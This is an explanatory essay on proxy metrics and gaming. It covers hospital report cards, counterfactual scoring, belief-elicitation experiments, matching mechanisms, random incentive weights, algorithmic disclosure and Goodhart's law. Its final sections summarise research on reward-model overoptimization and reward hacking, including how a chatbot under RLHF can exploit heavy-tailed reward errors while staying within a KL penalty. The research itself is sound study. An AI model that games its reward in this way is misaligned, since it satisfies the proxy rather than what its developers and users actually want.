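Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, found a more encouraging response when they followed individual New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first identified a hospital as having high mortality, the hospital did about five fewer bypasses a month, or 10 per cent of the average hospital's volume. The drop was among less severely ill patients, and the number of severely ill patients did not change. The hospital's risk-adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8 per cent before the state flagged it. Some of that fall may be luck, since a hospital with unusually bad figures in one period tends to do better in the next.

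This does not contradict the earlier study, because Cutler and colleagues compared flagged hospitals with others in the same state. That comparison would not have shown whether report cards made every New York hospital more cautious.

Publishing grades may affect hospitals more than measuring their performance does. Chen and Meinecke studied Pennsylvania in the early 1990s, when hospitals knew the state was grading them but patients could not yet see the grades. They found almost no change in mortality. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) concludes that report cards affect quality and patient selection only when the public receives them.

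Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, call the avoidance of risky patients the most consistently documented unintended effect of public reporting. In one survey they cite, 66 per cent of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, whose outcome the state would not report. But a torn aorta is usually fatal without surgery, so a surgeon who ignored report cards might give the same answer.

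Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012), in *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, compared the use of angioplasty after heart attacks in three states that published results and seven that did not. According to a summary by NEJM, the rate was 37.7 per cent in the states that published results and 42.7 per cent in the others, with the widest gaps among patients at the highest risk. Yet overall mortality was no different. Perhaps many of the missing procedures would have done little good, or perhaps avoiding them helped some patients and harmed others.

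In 2006 New York stopped counting heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts cannot pump enough blood, in its public reporting. Angioplasty for these patients then rose by 28 per cent in New York and by 9 per cent in other states, and their deaths in hospital fell faster in New York, according to a study by McCabe and colleagues described in Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). But *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* found that the rate in Michigan rose from 41 to 58 per cent over similar periods, so New York's rise may partly reflect a wider trend.

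The exclusion gave hospitals another way to influence which cases counted. Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* notes that after the change, doctors used one test that can qualify a patient for exclusion more often in shock patients, even though they were using it less for heart attacks in general.

*Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) cites reviews that suggest publishing outcomes mostly improves them, but the underlying studies vary widely. Studies that count deaths only among treated patients can't show whether publication helps, because avoiding risky patients would lower that figure even if care didn't improve. There is fairly good evidence that report cards made some hospitals avoid risky patients, but less agreement about how much harm this did. The harm depends on how treatment would have affected the patients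 hospitals turned away, which the report cards didn't measure.

### Three ways to score the same hospital

Wang, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *On Counterfactual Metrics for Social Welfare*, model the regulator as a principal who wants to maximise patients' total welfare and the hospital as an agent who decides whom to treat. They show that a metric will align the two if it corrects the average outcome in two ways. It must account for what would have happened without treatment, which they call the counterfactual outcome, and add up the benefits instead of averaging them over treated patients.

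Let m₁ be a patient's chance of survival with treatment and m₀ her chance without it. If the hospital treats n patients, the regulator could score it in any of these ways, with each sum running over the treated patients:

- average outcome of the treated: Σm₁/n
- average treatment effect on the treated: Σ(m₁ − m₀)/n
- total treatment effect: Σ(m₁ − m₀).

Suppose the hospital has three groups of 100 patients.

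| Group | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated | Lives saved by treating the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 0.98 | 0.99 | −1 |
| Moderately ill | 0.90 | 0.70 | +20 |
| Severely ill | 0.60 | 0.20 | +40 |

The best policy is to treat the moderately and severely ill, which saves 60 lives. Regret is the number of lives lost compared with that policy. We assume the hospital cares only about its score, must treat at least one group, and treats either everyone in a group or no one.

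| Metric | Groups treated | Score | Lives saved | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome of the treated | Mildly ill | 0.98 | −1 | 61 |
| Average treatment effect on the treated | Severely ill | 0.40 | 40 | 20 |
| Total treatment effect | Moderately and severely ill | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Scoring the hospital on the average outcome leads it to treat the only people whom treatment harms. In general, the hospital's best response is to treat the patients with the highest m₁, whether or not they need help. Regret can therefore exceed the total benefit that good treatment could have achieved.

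When the hospital is scored on the average treatment effect, it does best by treating the patients who gain most. As long as somebody benefits from treatment, the hospital will not do harm on balance, but regret can still be almost as large as the whole possible gain. Suppose the hospital can now choose patients individually, and one more arrives whose chance of survival would rise from 0.20 to 0.61 with treatment. Her gain of 0.41 is the largest, so the hospital gets its best score by treating her alone. It then saves 0.41 lives on average, when it could have saved 60.41.

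Treating an extra patient raises the average effect only if the effect on her is above that average. Adding the moderately ill to the severely ill would save 20 more lives but would cut the average effect from 0.40 to 0.30. The total effect rises whenever m₁ exceeds m₀, which is exactly when the regulator would want the hospital to treat. Regret under the total is therefore zero for any mix of patients. The hospital's payoff changes by the same amount as V, as an agent's does when the principal sells it the enterprise.

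A total also has to account for what would have happened without treatment. If the regulator just counted the treated patients who survived, the hospital would treat all 300, because each has some chance of surviving. That would lead to only one extra death here, but it could lead to many if the treatment were more dangerous.

The regulator may also care about costs. If the money for one treatment could save 0.3 lives elsewhere, she can subtract 0.3 from the score for each patient treated. The hospital would then treat only the severely ill, which is the right choice given what the money could do elsewhere.

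### When the hospital knows more than the regulator

The total treatment effect is harder to measure than a death rate, because nobody observes how a treated patient would have done without treatment. The regulator has to predict m₀ from what she knows about similar patients, and the hospital usually knows more.

Suppose she cannot tell the groups apart. She knows only that 189 of the 300 patients would survive untreated, a rate of 0.63, so she credits the hospital with each treated patient's actual outcome minus 0.63.

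| Group | Credit per patient treated | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | +0.35 | −0.01 |
| Moderately ill | +0.27 | +0.20 |
| Severely ill | −0.03 | +0.40 |

The hospital treats the mildly and moderately ill. It is credited with saving 62 lives but has saved 19. Regret is 41, compared with 20 under an accurately measured average effect. A metric of the right form can therefore produce more regret than one of the wrong form if the regulator's predictions are poor enough.

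Wang and colleagues limit this loss by the degree to which the hospital knows more than the regulator. One such bound has a short derivation. Let b be the regulator's prediction of m₀. The hospital treats a patient if m₁ exceeds b, while the best policy treats her if m₁ exceeds m₀. The two decisions can differ only if m₁ lies between b and m₀, and the mistake then costs |m₁ − m₀|, which is at most |b − m₀|. Adding up over all patients gives

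regret ≤ Σ|m₀ − b|.

In the example, the bound is 100 × (0.36 + 0.07 + 0.43) = 86, about twice the actual regret. The bound is zero if the regulator predicts untreated survival as well as the hospital does. The hospital may still know more about how patients will respond to treatment, but this does no harm because the regulator observes treated patients' outcomes directly. Wang and colleagues connect this to a familiar problem in causal inference, in which patients who look alike in the data differ in ways the researcher can't see.

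More data usually helps, but an incomplete improvement can make things worse. A fourth group might contain 100 dying patients, whose chance of survival is 0.05 untreated and 0.10 treated. If the regulator cannot tell any of the groups apart, her prediction falls to 0.485 for everyone. The hospital then treats everyone except the dying and saves 59 of a possible 65 lives.

Now suppose she learns to identify the dying and predicts their survival correctly. The hospital starts treating them, which saves 5 lives. But her prediction for the remaining patients goes back to 0.63, so the hospital stops treating the severely ill and 40 more of them die. The number of lives saved falls from 59 to 24. Her predictions are more accurate and the bound on regret falls from 144 to 86, but actual regret rises from 6 to 41. Before adding a variable to a risk adjustment, a regulator should therefore work out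 which treatment decisions it would change.

The regulator can avoid much of the problem by counting every patient with the illness, treated or not. In the original example, 189 of the 300 patients survive if the hospital treats nobody, and 249 survive if it follows the best policy. A hospital that wants the most survivors will therefore choose that policy, even if the regulator can't distinguish the groups. Subtracting a fixed prediction from the number of survivors would not change the hospital's choice.

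Dranove and colleagues suggest a similar change, which is to report on patients with a particular illness instead of patients who had a particular operation. California and Wisconsin already reported deaths by illness, and the study found no robust evidence that this changed how many operations surgeons did or which patients got them. Heart failure among heart attack patients in those states fell by 0.6 percentage points. But the two states' report cards used less detailed clinical data, and doctors may have paid them little attention.

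Counting everyone works only if the hospital can't choose who enters the count. If the hospital could turn patients away, and the regulator still expected 63 per cent of those admitted to survive, the hospital would admit the mildly ill and leave them untreated, admit and treat the moderately ill, and refuse the severely ill. It would save 20 lives instead of 60. The danger is smaller for emergencies such as heart attacks than for illnesses that require a referral.

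### Ranking hospitals

A hospital can use the total treatment effect to decide whom to treat, but the measure can mislead a patient choosing between hospitals. A hospital that treats twice as many similar patients equally well gets twice the score. Even among hospitals of the same size, the score depends on which patients come in.

Suppose two hospitals each treat 400 patients, and hospital B is better with both kinds.

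| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill patients | 100 | 300 |
| Gain in survival for each | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Severely ill patients | 300 | 100 |
| Gain in survival for each | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Total treatment effect | 140 | 111 |

Hospital A ranks first because it has more severely ill patients, who gain more from treatment at any hospital. Dividing by 400 would not change the ranking, since A's average gain would be 0.35 and B's about 0.28.

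Wang and colleagues show that counterfactual metrics can give patients reasonable rankings if each hospital's results are reweighted to a common mix of patients. The two hospitals together have equal numbers of moderately and severely ill patients, so each group gets a weight of one half. A then scores 0.30 and B scores 0.335, which ranks the better hospital first.

The regulator should divide the total gain for each kind of patient by the number of that kind who arrive, whether or not the hospital treats them. The hospital then still gains by treating everyone who would benefit. If she divided by the number treated, the averaging problem would return, because a hospital could raise its average by treating only the most promising of its moderately ill patients.

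Reweighting can nevertheless distort decisions when a hospital can't treat everyone. Suppose A has room for only 100 operations. Each moderately ill patient adds 0.20 × 0.5/100 = 0.0010 to its reweighted score, and each severely ill one adds 0.40 × 0.5/300 = 0.0007. A would therefore treat the moderately ill and save 20 lives, whereas the unweighted total would lead it to treat the severely ill and save 40. A regulator could pay hospitals based on the unweighted total and publish the reweighted figure for patients, but if hospitals care more about their reputation than the payment, the published figure will still influence whom they treat.

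## Deciding how much of the scheme to explain or publish

A regulator who scores hospitals has to decide how much of the formula to publish, and anyone who runs an auction, a survey or a bonus plan faces the same choice. If honesty is each agent's best choice, the danger is that agents will misunderstand the scheme and hurt themselves by lying. But they may game a scheme that rewards an imperfect proxy if they understand it well enough.

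### A payment rule for honest probabilities

Researchers often want to know how likely someone thinks an event is, and pay for accuracy so that she will answer carefully. Suppose a computer has picked either a red urn or a blue one, and a participant reports a probability q that it picked red. Under the binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed in 2013, she wins a fixed prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is blue. If she really believes the probability is p, her overall chance of winning is

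p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when she is honest. The table shows her chances if she believes red has a probability of 0.8.

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

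Older rules paid more money for more accurate answers, so a risk-averse person had a reason to hedge by moving her report towards 0.5. Here there is only one prize, and an honest report gives her the best chance of winning it. But a small lie costs her very little. With a prize of $8, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 costs her 8 cents on average. If the less likely outcome occurs, it raises her chance of winning from 36 to 51 per cent.

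### What people did when they saw the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, argue that a scheme should also be behaviourally incentive compatible, and propose two modest tests. First, telling people more about the incentives should make them more honest. Second, when people choose directly among the payoffs, without being asked about their beliefs, most should pick the one the theory predicts.

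Researchers tested the binarized scoring rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh, with about 60 in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, they told participants the chance that the urn was red, such as 8 in 10, and then asked them to report it, so the researchers knew the honest answer. They told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning, and varied only what else participants learned about the payments.

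| What else participants learned | False reports | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Their chance of winning, after each round (first two rounds) | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| The same (last two rounds) | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| The exact chances for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The exact chances, with a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 39.8% |

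Full information about the payments nearly doubled the rate of false reports and pulled reports towards 50 per cent. When the true chance was not 50 per cent, 28 per cent of reports from fully informed participants moved towards 50, compared with 6 per cent from participants given no information.

Some participants apparently failed to combine the two chances of winning, which is why the calculator helped. Others seem to have wanted insurance. One stayed close to 50 because doing so gave a 75 per cent chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked. Participants' measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported.

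For the second test, 162 people chose among 11 pairs of lottery tickets that gave the same chances of winning as the scoring rule. Most failed to choose the best pair. When the red ticket had a 20 per cent chance of counting, 51 per cent of them chose a pair nearer the centre than the best one.

These errors can change what a researcher concludes. Danz and colleagues reran a well-known study of gender and competition, in which participants estimate their chance of coming first in a group of four. When participants weren't given details of the payments, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. When they were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. But the difference between those two gaps has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could be due to chance.

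The main result is better supported, though it still needs a large test on new participants. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) confirmed the pull towards the centre by reanalysing the original data. *Replication* (Lehmann, 2025) reports a new registered experiment that aimed to recruit 140 people at a conference but ended with 8. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review of experiments, concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs all discourage honesty.

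Complicated payments may also not be worth using at all. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared them online with asking people without paying for accuracy. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, they report that the payments' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data. Earlier studies that Danz and colleagues cite, however, found that paying for accuracy helped.

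Hiding the payments would get a designer more accurate reports at first, but the incentives would no longer be the reason people were honest. The improvement may not last, either. Within four rounds, participants who saw their chances of winning only after each round were misreporting as often as fully informed ones.

A better remedy is to ask a simpler question, so that lying greatly reduces the chance of winning a prize. Suppose the designer asks only which urn is more likely and gives a prize for a correct answer. Someone who believes red has a probability of 0.8 then expects to win 80 per cent of the time by being honest and 20 per cent by lying. Lying now lowers the chance of winning by 60 percentage points instead of 1. The designer learns only that the person thinks red is more likely than blue, but this is often all she needs. If her decision depends on whether the probability is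 above 0.3, she can let people choose between a prize if the urn is red and a lottery ticket with a 30 per cent chance of the same prize. Errors would then be likely mainly among people whose beliefs are close to 0.3.

### Explaining the steps or explaining why honesty is safe

Many school systems and medical residency programmes use a procedure called deferred acceptance to assign applicants to places. In the case of schools, each pupil submits a ranking of schools, and each school has an order of priority among pupils. A computer then does the following:

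1. Each pupil without a place applies to the highest school on her list that has not yet rejected her.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the others, including any it had kept in an earlier round.
3. The rounds repeat until no pupil without a place has a school left to try, and the provisional places become final.

Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for the pupils. Suppose Ann prefers school A but thinks she is more likely to get into B. Ranking A first doesn't hurt her chance at B, because B's places stay provisional until the end. If A rejects her, she can still apply to B with the same priority as if she had applied there first.

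Applicants often rank dishonestly anyway. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a better explanation would help. The 542 participants, some at Cornell University and some online, each competed with three computerised players for four prizes. Each participant received one of five descriptions with training, played ten paid rounds, and then answered 18 questions about whether ranking honestly was safe.

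Two of the descriptions used what the researchers call a menu, which is the set of prizes a participant could get. The other players' rankings and everyone's priorities determine this set, and her own ranking cannot change it. She receives whichever prize in the set she ranked highest, so she has no reason to rank dishonestly.

| Description | Score on questions about honesty | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
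| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| The usual account of the steps | 56% | 56% |
| The steps, rearranged to show how to work out the menu | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook statement that honesty is safe | 62% | 53% |
| The menu, without the steps behind it | 71% | 59% |

Seventy-six per cent of the participants who learned the usual steps could work out a complete match correctly on their first attempt. Yet they scored only slightly better on the questions about honesty than people who knew almost nothing about the procedure. Describing the menu without the steps worked best.

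The descriptions affected behaviour less than understanding. But most participants who scored above about 75 to 80 per cent on understanding ranked honestly in 80 to 100 per cent of rounds, compared with about half of rounds for everyone else. Better understanding may have caused this, or careful people may have done well at both. None of the descriptions advised participants what to do, so the experiment doesn't show how well plain advice would work. In the urn experiment, Danz and colleagues told everyone that accuracy was best, and many still misreported once they saw the numbers.

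### Making honesty obvious

A designer can also change the procedure so that participants need less explanation. Shengwu Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) proposes a stricter standard than the dominant strategy. Honesty is obviously dominant if, at the first moment an agent could depart from it, the worst possible outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing. An agent can then see that honesty is best without working through what everyone else might do.

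The second-price auction fails this test. Suppose a bidder values a painting at 50 and considers bidding 60. The worst result of honestly bidding 50 is that she gains nothing. The best result of bidding 60 is that nobody else bids much and she gets the painting almost free. To see that bidding 60 is a mistake, she has to compare it with bidding 50 for each possible rival bid.

In an auction with a rising price, whenever a bidder considers deviating from honest bidding, the worst she can get by staying honest is at least as good as the best she can get by deviating. If a bidder values the item at 50, leaving at 40 gives her nothing, while staying in until 50 gives her nothing at worst. When the price reaches 50, leaving gives her nothing, and staying cannot give her more. If bidders are honest, the winner and the price are about the same as in the second-price auction.

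In Li's laboratory experiments, people followed the dominant strategy more often when it was obvious, though the reason may not be the one in the theory. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated the auction experiment in 2022 with several intermediate versions. Bids improved when people saw a rising price after they had submitted sealed bids, and again when bidders could see rivals drop out. Letting people bid as the price rose, the change that makes honesty obvious in Li's sense, had no significant effect of its own.

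Obvious procedures are also not always available. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved that, in general, no obvious procedure can guarantee a stable match, in which no pupil has a better claim to a place she would prefer. Deferred acceptance does, so school systems that want a stable match usually have to rely on explanation.

### Keeping the weights uncertain

When a scheme rewards an imperfect proxy, explaining the scheme clearly may help agents game it. People have long suggested keeping the details vague as a defence. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict the questions. *U.S. News*, by contrast, published the weights in its ranking of US law schools, and some schools cut full-time places to raise their students' median test score, or created temporary jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment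 rate.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when uncertainty about the weights helps the principal more than it hurts. In their model, an agent has two tasks, both measured with some error, and the principal wants a balance between them. Only the agent knows which task he finds easier.

Suppose a hospital manager can work on waiting times and on preventing infections, and a unit of effort on whichever task he finds harder is as tiring as 1.25 units on the easier one. If he puts e₁ into the easier task and e₂ into the harder one, his cost is (e₁ + 1.25e₂)²/2. V is the larger effort plus three times the smaller. If the hospital announces a reward of 1 per unit on each measure, he puts one unit into the easier task and none into the harder one, so V is only 1.

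The hospital could correct this by paying 1.25 for the harder task, but it does not know which task the manager finds harder, and it cannot find out by offering a choice of contracts. A contract that pays extra for preventing infections would get a manager who finds that hard to balance the two tasks, but it is even more attractive to a manager who finds it easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts with fixed rates can get both kinds of manager to work on both tasks.

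Now suppose the hospital announces that it will toss a coin after the work is done and pay 2.25 per unit for just one of the two measures. A manager who neglected infections would get nothing if the toss selected that measure. Because he is risk-averse, extra pay is worth more to him in that case, so he insures himself by doing some of the harder task. He does more of it until a little more pay is worth 1.25 times as much to him after an unlucky toss as after a lucky one. In this model, the gap between his efforts on the two tasks is ln(1.25)/(2.25r), where r is his risk aversion.

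| Scheme | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task | V | Cost of effort | Cost of the coin toss's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reward of 1 for each measure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin toss, r = 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.70 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Coin toss, r = 4 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 1.76 | 0.5 | 0.002 |

The hospital pays the more risk-averse manager less to compensate for the coin toss, because he leaves less of his pay to chance. A manager with risk aversion r below about 0.1 would accept the gamble and do only the easier task.

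The coin toss also makes measurement errors more costly, because it ties the manager's pay to a single measure at a high rate. If the errors are independent with variance σ² and r is 1, the risk costs 2.53σ², compared with σ² under the published rewards. The coin toss then produces more surplus only if σ² is below about 0.45, and the best published menu would overtake it at an even lower σ². The hospital could spread the risk by paying something for both measures, with the coin deciding which counts more. But if the lower rate reached 80 per cent of the higher one, the manager would go back to doing only the easier task.

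### When uncertainty helps and when it backfires

Ederer and colleagues identify several cases in which fixed, published weights are better:

- The principal knows which task the agent finds harder, and so can pay more for it.
- The agent doesn't mind risk enough to insure himself.
- Balance is worth less to the principal than the agent saves by specialising.

If balance between the tasks matters enough, random weights work better when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when he is very risk-averse and the measures are precise. They also work better when the errors in the two measures are very small or nearly always move together, because spreading his pay over both measures would then do little to reduce his risk. At the extreme, the principal does almost as well as if she knew which task he found easier.

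These conclusions are theoretical and assume that pay rises linearly with each measure after the coin toss. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated published formula could in principle give the agent the same incentives without the gamble and at a lower cost, but they argue that it would be hard to describe and understand. A principal who can explain a formula that pays extra for balanced results should therefore consider it before using a coin.

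Random weights also affect only how an agent divides his effort among the things the principal measures. They give him no reason to do unmeasured work, and they don't stop him from padding each measure separately. If *U.S. News* had hidden its weights, the law schools could still have created temporary jobs, as long as they knew that employment counted.

The hospital keeps very little secret in this scheme. The manager knows both measures, both possible formulas and the odds, but not the result of the toss, which has not happened yet. In the model, the principal does at least as well if she chooses the formula herself after seeing the manager's performance. She will choose the cheaper one, which gives more weight to the measure he neglected, so he has even more reason to balance his work. But this depends on her wanting the right balance, and nobody outside could check how she chose.

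### The case for publication

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that designers of decision-making systems are often agents themselves. A government department or a bank that scores applicants makes decisions that affect the public, and its own interests may lead it to choose a cheap or biased proxy. Secrecy then protects the designer from the people it should serve. They mention that a tool Amazon developed to screen CVs systematically disadvantaged women.

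They also think that designers exaggerate the danger of gaming. Publishing a detail can seriously increase gaming only if four conditions all hold:

1. The proxy is loose enough to leave room for gaming.
2. People can change the characteristic that the detail concerns.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
4. The change improves their score without making them any more deserving.

Much information fails at least one of these conditions. An applicant can't change the system's objective, its training data, or her own age. If a lender reveals that it rewards paying bills on time, some people will learn to do so and become safer borrowers, which the lender should welcome. Publication also lets people challenge mistakes in their own cases and outsiders find errors that the designer has missed or prefers to ignore.

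The same reasoning applies to truthful schemes. Cofone and Strandburg report that New York City keeps parts of its school admissions process secret, partly because officials fear parents would game it. If the matching procedure makes honest ranking a dominant strategy, understanding the procedure gives parents no reason to rank dishonestly. They might still try to change facts that affect priority, such as their address, but officials can check those directly.

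When gaming is a real danger, Cofone and Strandburg recommend disclosing different amounts to different audiences, so that an auditor can see the whole formula while applicants see only part of it. They also suggest using patterns of error to decide when a designer must reveal more. Suppose a benefits office has 500 eligible and 500 ineligible applicants, and its secret score wrongly rejects 100 of the eligible ones but wrongly accepts only 10 of the ineligible ones. The office may have a good reason for this, but it may also care more about saving money than about helping people who qualify. They would require the office to justify its secrecy or disclose more if it had such a strong imbalance, or a large difference in errors between social groups.

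Publishing these error rates gives applicants almost no help in gaming the score. But measuring them requires finding out who was really eligible, so an auditor would need to investigate a random sample of both approved and rejected applicants.

Cofone and Strandburg make a legal argument and do not measure how much gaming a given disclosure would cause, but their conclusion is compatible with the model of random weights. That model assumes the principal wants the right thing, while they worry about principals who don't. A public coin toss deals with both gaming and principals with the wrong aims, because outsiders can examine the measures, the possible weights and the odds before anyone starts work.

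### What to publish

A designer should first check whether honesty is, in theory, each agent's best choice. If it is, she should explain why by stating what an agent's own report can and cannot change, before she describes any steps or formulas. She can then show the detailed payoffs to a random half of a trial group whose true answers she knows. If that half answers less honestly than the other, she should simplify the question or change the procedure.

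If the scheme rewards a proxy, the principal should check for each detail whether publishing it would meet all four conditions for gaming. The table shows what to do in each case.

| Situation | What to publish | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty is best, and seeing the payoffs makes people more honest | The reason honesty is safe, the rule and the payoffs | Nothing |
| Honesty is best, but seeing the payoffs makes people less honest | The reason honesty is safe and the rule in words, with exact payoffs for anyone who asks | Nothing, but replace the payoffs with simpler ones |
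| The scheme rewards a proxy, and a detail fails at least one condition for gaming | That detail | Nothing, apart from other people's private data |
| Agents could neglect one of several good measures, and random weights suit the case | The measures, the possible weights and the odds | The draw, which takes place after the work |
| Agents could game a detail, and random weights would not help | The goal, the sources of data and the error rates, with the full formula for an independent auditor | That detail, until the designer has a better proxy |

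## Checking a proxy under stronger optimisation

A designer usually tests a proxy on the behaviour she can see at the time. She may later raise the piece rate, pick winners from a larger pool or employ a more capable agent. Each change increases optimisation pressure, the strength of the push towards high values of P. Baker's condition, that effort must change P and V in proportion, then has to hold for actions that nobody took during the test.

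### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference about monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A blog post, *goodharts law* (2018), reproduces what appears to be his own later account. The account describes the remark as a throwaway joke, made because monetary relationships had broken down most severely where central banks had adopted them as targets.

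In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a paper on social programmes, Campbell (1976) argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort whatever it is meant to monitor. The popular version of Campbell's law, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, came later and is too strong, because some proxies keep working under heavy pressure.

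### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

- **Regressional:** Selecting for P also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. It will get some tall people who play badly.
- **Extremal:** High values of P lie outside the range in which anyone checked the relationship. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a formula that predicts damage from its readings will fail in a severe storm.
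- **Causal:** P and V share a cause, and raising P directly doesn't raise V. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, suggest that informative answers may tend to be both long and good. Selecting for length then produces longer answers but not better ones.
- **Adversarial:** Agents with other goals exploit the proxy. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. The Sears mechanics who sold unnecessary repairs are a better documented case.

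Regressional failure is the mildest, because the team's players will still be better than average if height helps at all. The designer only has to expect less V than P suggests. The other three kinds of failure can make V fall as P rises.

### How selection picks out errors

Suppose P is V plus an error, where V and the error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they vary equally, each contributes half of any given P on average. An item selected with P = 4 therefore has an expected V of 2.

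Now suppose the error is usually 0 but is 10 in one case out of 100. An item with P = 3 is either a good item without an error (V = 3) or a terrible one with an error (V = −7). Values of −7 are so rare that V is almost certainly 3. An item with P = 10 is either an extremely good item without an error (V = 10) or an average one with an error (V = 0), and the second is far more likely. In general, the odds that an item contains the error are e^(10P − 50)/99, which is 1 to 99 at P = 5 and more than 200 to 1 at P = 6.

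The table adds a third kind of error, which follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution like the normal but with extreme values much more often.

| P of the selected item | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, rare error of 10 | Expected V, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | −4.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

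A designer who tested the proxies only up to P = 5 would choose the one with the rare error, because it looks almost perfect in that range. It fails abruptly just above P = 5, and she would see no sign of this in her test results.

### Light and heavy tails

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of extreme selection depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rarer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) covers the case where the error is independent of V. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, expected V rises without limit as the designer selects for higher P. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than V's, expected V returns to the average for unselected items, as in the Cauchy column.

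These results describe limits, which a real scheme may never approach. The rare error of 10 is technically light-tailed because it can't exceed 10. Expected V starts to rise again above P = 6, but doesn't get back to 4.9 until P is almost 15.

The error may also depend on V. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study cases where it does. If V and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, selecting items with P above a high threshold m gives an expected V of about

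m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Expected V rises with m whenever V varies more than the error, and the proof covers this case. If the error varies more and tends to be large where V is low, expected V can fall as m rises. For example, if V has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra unit of P lowers expected V by 0.25. When V and the error are jointly normal, this slope is the same at every level of P, so a test at low pressure would reveal the problem.

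The correlation between V and P among the selected items falls towards zero even when V keeps rising. A falling correlation can therefore be harmless, so a designer should track the average V of the items she selects.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a heavy-tailed case in which V can't be negative and large errors are most likely where V is low. Expected V then falls to zero, its minimum. In one version, doubling the threshold for P cuts expected V to a quarter of its previous value.

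Heavy tails can also make a common safeguard in AI training fail. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a chatbot to score highly on it. They subtract a penalty from the score for departing from the original chatbot, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a chatbot can get an arbitrarily high average score while barely departing from the original.

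For example, suppose the original chatbot's answers score above t with probability 1/t². If training raises the chance of a score above one million to 1 in 100,000, the average score rises by at least 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015, and V hardly changes because almost every answer is the same as before. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models looked mostly light-tailed, but those models date from 2024 or earlier. The favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of V, and the researchers doubt that this is true in practice.

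### Proxies that no change of behaviour can exploit

A designer could try to avoid having to estimate errors by finding a proxy that is safe under any optimisation pressure. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise P while lowering V. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and it may involve chance.

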